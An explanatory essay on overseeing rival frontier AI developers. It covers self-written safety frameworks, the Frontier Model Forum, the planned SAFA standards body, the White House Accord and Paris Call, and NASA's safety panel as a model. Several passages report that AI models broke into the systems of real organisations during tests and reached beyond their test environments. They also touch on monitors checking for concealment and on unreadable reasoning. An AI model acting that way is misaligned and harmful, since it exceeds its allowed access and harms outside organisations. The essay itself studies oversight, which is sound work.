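# Safety oversight bodies and public reporting among competing AI developers

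## What would a safety oversight body for rival AI developers do?

A safety oversight body is an organisation that sets safety standards for several companies, checks whether they meet them, reports on what it finds, or penalises those that fall short. Some belong to governments and others to the industries they oversee. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have so far worked largely without one. Each writes most of its own safety rules and judges for itself whether it has followed them, while competing hard with the others.

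These companies are the frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the group changes over time. In December 2026 it includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI compete with them. They sell similar products to the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. They also watch one another's release dates, because the leading model may be overtaken within a month.

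### Each developer as its own judge

A model spends a long time inside the company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests the model in isolated computer environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which the public or other companies get access. At each stage, OpenAI itself evaluates whether the protections are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of the company's own leaders according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

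OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI wrote it, applies it and can change it. The company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and set out the safeguards under which it would release the model anyway. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is voluntary by the company's own description and has gone through nine versions since September 2023.

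The law limits this only slightly. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, as Tam explains in *United States*, but developers still decide most of what their frameworks require.

AI developers that judge the safety of their own models have sometimes acted against their commercial interests. OpenAI paused training in 2026 and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, under its own rules. But a company that judges its own models also wants to release them. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early so that the company can meet its deadlines.

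Rivalry makes this worse, because how much a precaution sets a developer back depends on what its rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and, as Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic split the policy into plans it expects to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stopped and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This conclusion is convenient for a company that wants to keep building, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. It is still a recognisable collective action problem, because every developer might accept a burdensome safeguard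 if the others did too, but none wants to adopt it alone.

OpenAI has a similar clause. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the situation has really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met those conditions. It has also complained of having to decide in the dark: InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays its statement that the pause came at a competitive cost, and that the company took the decision without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. (The claim about cost is OpenAI's own.)

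### Four jobs, and why one body need not do them all

An oversight body could help with this in four different ways.

An oversight body could set standards that specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for, how well a safeguard must hold up under attack, and who inside the company may approve a release. It could examine developers by testing their models, reading their records and interviewing their staff. It could report publicly, so that customers, legislators and rival developers learn what it found. It could also impose penalties for bad findings, such as a fine, expulsion from a membership scheme or an order to stop.

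Public reports would partly address OpenAI's complaint, since each developer could see what the others do. They would not be enough to address Anthropic's, because a developer that learns its rival is careless may feel more pressure to keep up. Relieving that pressure requires a common standard and some reason for developers to follow it.

Recent proposals divide oversight among several bodies. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety requirements for frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan in which a new regulator would enforce the rules with "significant penalties", the existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, and independent evaluators would have a right to examine models. A week later California's governor released recommendations. According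 to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, independent organisations would do the testing, developers would report incidents, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Both are proposals, and the Australian announcement came without draft legislation.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose separating safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation, and funding each separately, so that no AI company's money goes into deciding what "safe" means. Companies could still pay for shared testing tools. They point to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Another argument for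 dividing the work is that engineers will probably speak more freely to someone who cannot fine their employer.

However, when one organisation examines and another holds the power to act, findings can go unaddressed. The same three writers observe that AI has no wider system for turning assessment results into changes in how companies deploy their models.

### Panel, evaluator, auditor, regulator

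Four kinds of organisation come up often in this debate, and people often use their names loosely. One example shows how their work differs. OpenAI states that it now monitors all internal deployments in which its frontier models can use tools, meaning they can operate other software as well as write text.

An evaluator is an outside group that tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. To check OpenAI's claim, it might give the model tasks that reward concealment and count how often the monitor misses something. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and private laboratories such as Transluce do this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the UK institute and its American counterpart has found safety problems that developers then fixed. The tests can also be dangerous. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned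 Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during the UK institute's tests.

An auditor checks whether a developer's claims are true and its controls are as described. For example, it would ask OpenAI for a list of every internal deployment, compare the list with the monitoring logs, and look for any deployment that someone forgot. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for one form of auditing, in which outsiders check a developer against its own published policy. The weakness is that a developer with an undemanding policy can pass. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to cover both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards.

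An expert safety panel is a standing group of specialists that reviews safety practice and issues findings and recommendations but does not run the work. Its members could read the evaluator's and auditor's results and talk to the engineers. They could then ask questions that the evaluator and auditor did not have to ask, such as whether monitoring is reliable enough to justify how much OpenAI depends on it, and what happens when a model stops revealing its reasoning in a form that monitors can read. A panel is useful mainly for its members' judgement and their memory of earlier reviews, which lets them check the following year whether anything has changed.

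A regulator is a public authority with legal powers. It could require the monitoring, demand the logs, and fine the company or halt the deployment. Under the European Union's AI Act, a Scientific Panel of experts gives advice and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

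Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. A self-regulatory organisation gets its funding from an industry and writes and applies rules for its members, with or without government supervision. The example AI companies cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency.

### What a client adds

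A panel or an auditor with no legal power can still influence a company if it works for someone who has power over that company. Often this is a client, who can write safety requirements into the contract.

Suppose a couple hire a builder to put up a house. They know nothing about foundations, so they hire a surveyor and write her visits into the building contract. She inspects the steel in the foundation trench before concrete covers it, and the wiring before plasterboard hides it. The couple specify the grade of concrete and pay in stages, each due only after she has passed the work. If the foundations are bad, the couple withhold payment until the builder fixes them, and they can hire someone else to build the garage.

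The surveyor cannot order the builder to do anything. Her opinion matters because the couple can demand access, specify how the work is done, withhold payment and choose another builder. It also matters that the builder agreed to her visits before he got the job, and that she inspects the steel before it is covered. NASA is in a similar position when it buys spacecraft, on a much larger scale.

No one holds that position towards the frontier developers. They have millions of customers, and a person with a monthly subscription accepts the developer's terms or goes without. A bank or a hospital group has more room to bargain, for example over price or the handling of its data. But it is buying the use of a model that has already been trained, and it can see little of how that was done. It can switch to a competitor, but it knows just as little about that company's training. And no customer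 buys from all the developers on terms that cover training and internal use, so no single contract could hold them to the same standard there. Oversight can hardly leave those stages out. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal deployment because a model can do harm even if the developer never offers it to anyone outside.

The US Defense Department comes closest to being such a client. Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Nvidia among the companies with defence deals, and puts OpenAI's contract at up to $200 million. The department has also shown that it will drop a supplier. It cancelled its contract with Anthropic after the company raised concerns about the use of its tools for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But that dispute was about how a customer may use the product,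 not about the safety of training. The department has reportedly asked OpenAI for a custom tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would turn down very few requests. A client with this much leverage may or may not use it to press for more caution.

Outside examiners assess frontier developers under contracts that favor the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off agreements, rarely made public, that let the developer substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

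Events in 2026 made oversight urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic reported that three of its models had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that a model under evaluation had guessed its way into three organisations' websites in May. The company discovered this only in July, according to tv3.lt's *Nauji įsilaužimai*.

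These failures happened during testing, which a customer's contract does not normally cover. The industry's responses since then include the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan to set up a standards authority, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Whether these or any other arrangement can provide oversight depends on three questions. How could an expert panel and regular public reports work among competing companies? How much of what governments have learned about oversight as paying clients applies to an industry that has no such client? And what, in place of a contract, could make a developer act on a finding it would rather ignore?

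## Which joint bodies and pledges do AI developers have now?

As of December 2026, the frontier developers have one joint organisation in operation, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Six companies also signed a pledge, the White House Accord, in September, and a partly different group signed another, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with several governments in November. None of these arrangements gives anyone a stated power to penalise a developer. They differ in who belongs, who pays, what outsiders may see and what the public can read.

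| | Members | Funding | What it may see | What it publishes | If a member falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (founders); Amazon and Meta since 2024 | Its members | Whatever members choose to share | Briefs and technical reports | No published penalty |
| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it; membership rules still open | Mostly industry, under the original proposal | Undecided, including whether it would test models itself | Standards and incident-reporting rules, under the plan | No enforcement powers announced |
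| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | No common fund; each company hires its own auditor | No defined right of access for the auditor | No duty to publish | No penalty |
| Paris Call | Nine or ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus governments | No common fund | Outside evaluation "where appropriate" | "Non-sensitive" evaluation findings | No penalty in the text |

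### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit, so the companies whose safety work it discusses also pay its staff. It publishes short briefs and longer technical reports on topics such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities and what a safety framework should contain. The founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research.

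In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities, and flaws in their models or safeguards. This could help a good deal, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. But the members decide what to share, and the Forum has no inspectors who could ask for the rest. It also does not grade its members. A company that ignored a Forum report would lose little, except perhaps some goodwill among the others.

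By 2026 some of the Forum's own founders wanted a body that could do more.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a standards body on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He wanted the United States to lead it, and modelled it on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, rather than proposing a new federal agency. Developers would voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. Most board members would be independent of the companies, and the body's rules might later become legally binding.

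Most of the money would come from the companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis's reasoning that the body would need "world-class technical talent" and enough computing power for large-scale testing, both of which are expensive. The independent majority is presumably meant to keep the companies that fund the body from also controlling its decisions. How well that works would depend on who appoints the independent members and whether a large contributor could leave and stop paying, as it could under any voluntary scheme.

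A developer that waits 30 days for the review could lose much of its lead to a rival that skips it. A review that begins a month before release also comes after the company has trained the model and, in many cases, after its employees have begun using it.

Hassabis left open whether the government would be a partner. The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Stan relays that the draft won too little support inside the administration. Both explanations may well be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

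A body without the government was the companies' second choice. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a joint safety body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan for one without government oversight. Almost everything known about the plan comes from that report, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

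The proposed SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn companies' existing promises into specific practices. For example, if a company has promised to test for cyber risk, SAFA might specify which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what counts as a worrying result. Finally, it would decide who is qualified to audit a frontier developer.

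Certifying auditors could be the most useful of these, because several of the new pledges call for outside assessment and none defines who is competent to do it. A conflict of interest would also be easiest to hide there, because a lenient SAFA could certify undemanding auditors and let them approve unsafe models without approving any itself.

#### Who would do the testing?

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has an office for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that CAISI has the expertise or funding to examine increasingly complex models. 李 reports that some members of the working group want to add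 further tests to CAISI's, but they had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

The insiders may be right that CAISI is short of money, but the companies have an interest in saying so. The developers do not pay CAISI, so if most testing moved to SAFA because it could afford more computers and better salaries, testing might become more thorough but less independent. A larger budget for CAISI would address the same shortage, though only Congress and the administration can provide it.

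In June the US president ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine frontier models before their public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about the oversight of frontier models, but kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Developers can hardly show the public that they have met a standard the public can't read. A coalition of civil-society groups asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needs to see it while working on legislation and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

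#### Who would belong?

Membership was also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and its planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open-source models in the first round. Those companies would come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. This is reasonable in that a small developer with a modest model should not have to pay for tests designed for the strongest ones. But three companies would be deciding which of their competitors need assessment, and some in the industry fear that the threshold could become a barrier to entry. Without Meta, the members would also be accepting obligations that one of the largest frontier developers in the United States had not.

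The list of possible leaders reported in September included Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Few people know this field well enough to oversee it, and many of them, like Christiano, already have ties to a developer.

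The three companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as is publicly known, they had not launched it by early December. They also had not explained what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules.

### The White House Accord

While SAFA remained a plan, the Accord committed six companies to something at once. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The text takes up a single page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control:

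- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls from outside.
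- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a model in training reaches the open internet and the company's monitoring software misses it, the internal team should discover the gap when it tests the software. If the team misses the gap too, the auditor may still find it. Whoever finds it reports it to the directors, who are supposed to make sure engineers fix it. Large companies already handle financial risk this way. Unlike anything a customer could negotiate, this system covers training. Its weakness is that the company doesn't have to tell any outsider except the auditor about the gap.

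The Accord leaves out most of what would make the outside audits reliable. According to the National Law Review, it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test, what to report or whether to publish any of it. The government does not choose or approve the auditors. The Accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or method, so six companies could hire six firms that check different things. Even a reader with all the reports might be unable to tell which company was the most careful.

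The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose between tests of the model and checks on the company's controls, but a thorough review needs both.

The directors may also not be fully independent. A board committee can overrule managers who are in a hurry to release a model, but it is less able to do so at a company whose founder controls most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

The signatories got their first deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it owns. According to the White House statement quoted in CNA (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The companies "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They made a softer promise about directors,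 that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

The auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may have little to audit against for the first few weeks. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share the minimum standards or each write its own. If each writes its own, a company could pass by setting low standards. Reviews of a developer against its own safety framework have the same weakness. None of the deadlines is for publishing an audit.

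They do give outsiders something to check, though. In January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The administration will also have an occasion to respond around the start of February. In October it created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, and Crowell & Moring note that the group must report on risks and opportunities within 120 days.

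Several large companies did not join the agreement. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

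### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The Paris Call goes further than the Accord on publication. On 9 November, the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include test results and risk assessments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. If the signatories did this, outsiders could compare developers, which the Accord does not make possible. Developers also promised to be able to shut down a model during training, during internal use and after release.

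Most of these promises have loopholes. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that now allows evaluation on its own terms could argue that it already complies. The text also leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. The signatories did promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That could constrain developers considerably in a country with demanding standards, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no binding federal standards of this kind.

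It is not entirely clear who has signed the joint declaration, because two government lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is still changing, which explains the additions but not Sakana AI's absence.

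Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no level of danger at which all the signatories would agree to stop. Two developers could therefore publish the same alarming test result in the same format, and one could release its model while the other held back, without either breaking its pledge.

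The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented in London on 4 December, are less demanding. The ten principles grew out of a meeting of technology leaders in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation published them. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch, and that the people who wrote the principles did not intend them to shape regulation. One principle, quoted in WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", which no auditor could test a company against.

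### Who should hold the authority?

Many of the people who signed these documents disagree about what should come next.

Hassabis still favours a standards body. He stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair, and he has said he will spend more time on policy. OpenAI also supports a standards body but wants the state involved too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for national and international standards at the UN Security Council in September. OpenAI therefore seems to treat SAFA as something to build while it waits for a regulator, although a company that expects regulation also has a reason to set its preferred standards first.

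Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a federal agency with statutory power. In September he published a plan for outside evaluators with permanent access to developers, coordination between developers on safety standards, and coordination between governments. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he also asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could agree on standards. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

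Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported Amodei's plan and suggested that developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults, and more motive to do so than a consultant who hopes to be rehired. But they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find, and few companies would want a competitor studying an unreleased model. Musk's proposal would probably need a neutral body, much like SAFA, to decide which findings count.

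Zuckerberg and Huang oppose new structures. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for its own products' safety, and that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Huang objects to the warnings themselves, and called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science". Both signed the Accord, which fits Zuckerberg's view fairly well. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and it creates no organisation with authority over any of them. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

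In 2026, Meta was among the companies that disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid such incidents, which suggests that good incentives are not enough to prevent them. This does not prove that a shared body would have prevented them.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to three of his largest competitors writing them. (Cohere later signed the Paris Call, which governments helped draft.) Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. He fears rules that are too easy on everyone, which is nearly the opposite of Gomez's fear that they will be too hard on outsiders. A board with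 a real independent majority might help with both concerns. It would do less about a further objection, that an industry's own rules may take the place of a law.

According to 李, a person who has worked on the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public concern, and that doing so may not solve the problem. The Forum itself is some evidence for this. Three of its four founders are now planning SAFA because the Forum, more than three years after they founded it, cannot examine any of them.

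## How does an expert safety panel work when the government is the client?

Governments have long used outside experts to check work they pay for but can't fully judge themselves. NASA, the US space agency, has had a standing safety panel since 1968. The US Department of Energy has had a similar board for its nuclear weapons sites since 1988. In 2014 the British government set up a board to oversee the network equipment that British telecoms companies were buying from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. None of the three could order fixes, so each depended on its client's willingness to act.

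### NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel

In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel the following year. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the panel reviews safety studies and operating plans that NASA refers to it. It also advises Congress and the NASA Administrator on hazards, on whether safety standards are adequate, and on management and culture.

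The NASA Administrator appoints the members of the panel that will judge the agency. The statute, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chapter 311—Safety* (2010), allows at most nine members, of whom no more than four may be NASA employees, and sets six-year terms. Many members also have inside knowledge of NASA. The chair, Susan Helms, is a former NASA astronaut, and another member, Charlie Precourt, was an astronaut before he became a vice president of the aerospace contractor Northrop Grumman. This gives the panel expertise but makes it somewhat less independent of NASA and the industry. The panel reports to Congress as well as to the Administrator, which helps protect its independence. The six-year terms also help, because they outlast a presidential term and a new Administrator therefore inherits most of the panel.

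Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel do little technical analysis of their own. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a year of visits to NASA's centres, conversations with managers, employees and contractors, and direct observation of how NASA makes decisions. Whatever the subject, members ask how NASA discusses and settles questions of risk. They also watch how managers treat people who raise concerns, because engineers can learn to keep quiet if their concerns are dismissed.

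The panel normally holds public meetings every quarter and must by law send an annual report to the Administrator and Congress. The meetings let it raise problems between reports, but NASA has been slow to publish the minutes. In August 2026, NASA's *ASAP Minutes from Public Meetings* still listed no minutes later than February 2024, although the panel had met in public that June.

### From recommendation to closure

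Each formal recommendation gets a number and stays on a public list until the panel closes it. Each entry gives the panel's finding, what NASA should do, the reasons, and NASA's reply. The panel then adds a colour. Red marks a long-standing concern or one NASA has not adequately addressed. Yellow means the panel is not confident in NASA's response. Green means the work is going well enough but the panel is still following it. If there is no colour, NASA has not replied.

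At the end of 2024 the list contained five open recommendations, and the panel had closed two during the year.

| Year made | What the panel asked for | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A clearer law on who investigates accidents in crewed spaceflight | NASA agreed, but it and Congress had not settled on a process |
| 2019 | New spacesuits to replace ones about 40 years old | The contractor had withdrawn, leaving no developer |
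| 2021 | A strategy covering at least 20 years | NASA agreed and was working on it |
| 2021 | A "board of directors" for the whole agency | NASA accepted the aim but rejected a new board |
| 2023 | A detailed plan for moving from the International Space Station to commercial stations | NASA agreed, but had no well-articulated plan or supporting budget |

NASA can disagree with the panel, as it did over the board of directors, but the disagreement is public. A problem can also persist when NASA agrees with the panel. NASA tried to follow the panel's advice on spacesuits and hired a company to do the work, but the old suits were still in use in 2026.

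One recommendation that the panel closed in 2024 concerned the space station, which must eventually come down and could endanger people on the ground if its descent is uncontrolled. The panel first complained in 2012 that there was no well-defined and fully funded plan for this. It later closed a recommendation on the subject because NASA and its foreign partners seemed close to agreement, but issued another in 2022 after their talks exposed further problems. In June 2024 NASA funded a contract with SpaceX for a vehicle to steer the station down, and the panel accepted that as a sufficient response.

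The vehicle does not have to launch until 2029. The panel also had "grave concerns" that the money, more than $1 billion with the supporting launch infrastructure, would come out of the station's existing budget. Closing a recommendation means the panel accepts NASA's response, which can happen years before the danger is gone.

NASA released the panel's 2025 report in February 2026. Its three new recommendations were that NASA change how it buys human spaceflight systems, rethink the planned Artemis III Moon landing, and declare accidents and close calls promptly. The panel had concluded that Artemis III, as planned, could not be carried out with appropriate margins of safety. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis programme two days after the report's release. Administrator Jared Isaacman suggested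 that the timing was a coincidence, since NASA had already been discussing the changes. An advisory panel's influence is often hard to establish because the client may already be considering the changes it recommends.

### How a finding reaches Boeing or SpaceX

In 2014 NASA hired two rival companies to carry astronauts to the space station. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) puts the initial contracts at $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, first carried a crew in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and NASA brought the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in orbit.

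The panel has no authority over Boeing. It can raise concerns with NASA, which decides what Boeing must prove before Starliner may carry a crew again. In its 2024 report, the panel named the thrusters, a battery redesign, and work on the landing airbags as matters to resolve before NASA certified the capsule. Boeing needs that certification to provide the service it sold, so it has a strong reason to address those matters.

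The panel then follows up in public. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026) recounts that at the panel's June 2026 meeting, member Kent Rominger reported good progress in closing 72 observations from the flight and 22 of 28 anomalies. He named overheating around the thrusters as one of the obstacles to the next flight. Boeing's head of aerospace safety had also come to speak to the panel. However, most of the corrective work followed from a separate investigation that NASA's leaders had ordered, and the panel was mainly checking that the work continued.

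NASA also moved business from Boeing to SpaceX. In November 2025 it cut its firm order with Boeing from six flights to four. In May 2026 it said it would add six flights to SpaceX's contract, citing Boeing's technical problems and delays among its reasons.

SpaceX gets the same scrutiny. In 2023 the panel advised NASA to track problems across the company's whole fleet. The following year it listed several new problems, including a parachute that opened late, and warned against complacency and schedule pressure. But it praised SpaceX for telling NASA about faults that could affect the agency's missions, even when they had occurred on flights that other customers were paying for.

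All this depends on what the contract lets NASA see. For Starliner, NASA bought a transport service at a fixed price and left much of the development to Boeing. Universe Today's *Report Blames NASA and Boeing for Botched Starliner Flight Test* quotes Isaacman as saying that this "limited-touch" approach left NASA without the knowledge it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. The panel reached a similar conclusion in its 2025 report and recommended contracts that give NASA enough technical insight to manage the risks it is responsible for.

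The client's own motives can also interfere with oversight. NASA wanted two carriers so that it would never depend on one, and Isaacman said that its advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds" and put the crew at risk. NASA still wants Starliner. In September 2026 it announced further crew missions and plans to certify a new rocket (Dodson, 2026, *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans*). No astronauts will fly on the capsule until 2028, however (Fortune, 2026, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule*).

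### Where the panel failed

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, the departing chairman of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the space shuttle's safety. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The official inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, still portrayed the panel in August 2003 as having little influence on how NASA ran the shuttle. Members of Congress also criticised the panel as ineffective. All nine panel members resigned that September, which allowed NASA's Administrator to appoint a new panel.

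Congress afterwards required the panel to report every year on whether NASA was complying with the inquiry's recommendations. The panel also met in public more often, with NASA listing two open meetings in 2002 and four in 2004. These changes made the panel harder for NASA to ignore quietly, but did not give it the power to stop a launch.

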